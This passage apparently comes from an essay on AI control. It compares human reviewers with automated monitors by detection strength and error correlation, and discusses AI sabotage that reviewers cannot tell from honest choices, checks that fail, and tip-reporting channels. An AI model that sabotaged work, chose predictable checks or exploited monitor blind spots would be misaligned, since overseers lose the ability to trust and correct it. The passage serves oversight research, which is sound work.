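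As monitors improve, a person's errors must be less correlated with the monitor's for the person to add anything. With a monitor at a d′ of 3.0 and a person at 1.0, the formula gives no gain once the error correlation reaches 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the monitor at 1.5. A person who could overrule the stronger monitor would often make the result worse. This is a good reason not to let people dismiss its alarms after a quick look. It is a weaker reason to stop them from raising their own, because a reviewer who can only add alarms cannot remove the monitor's correct detections. The only downsides are then reading time and extra false alarms.

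The hardest objection is that reviewers who do not understand a proof, a training method or a large change to a program cannot tell sabotage from an honest choice, however much time they have. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI assistance may have to produce evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can check. But checks can fail too, as the students' own tests did in the experiment on misleading programs. A check is more convincing if the model under review did not choose it and could not predict it.

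Employees, customers and outside programmers who see the effects of an agent's work can report problems without reading transcripts, just as people send tips about fraud. Setting up a way to report takes little work compared with reviewing a million transcripts, and the tips don't depend on what a monitor flagged. However, this works only for misconduct with visible effects, and someone has to investigate each report.
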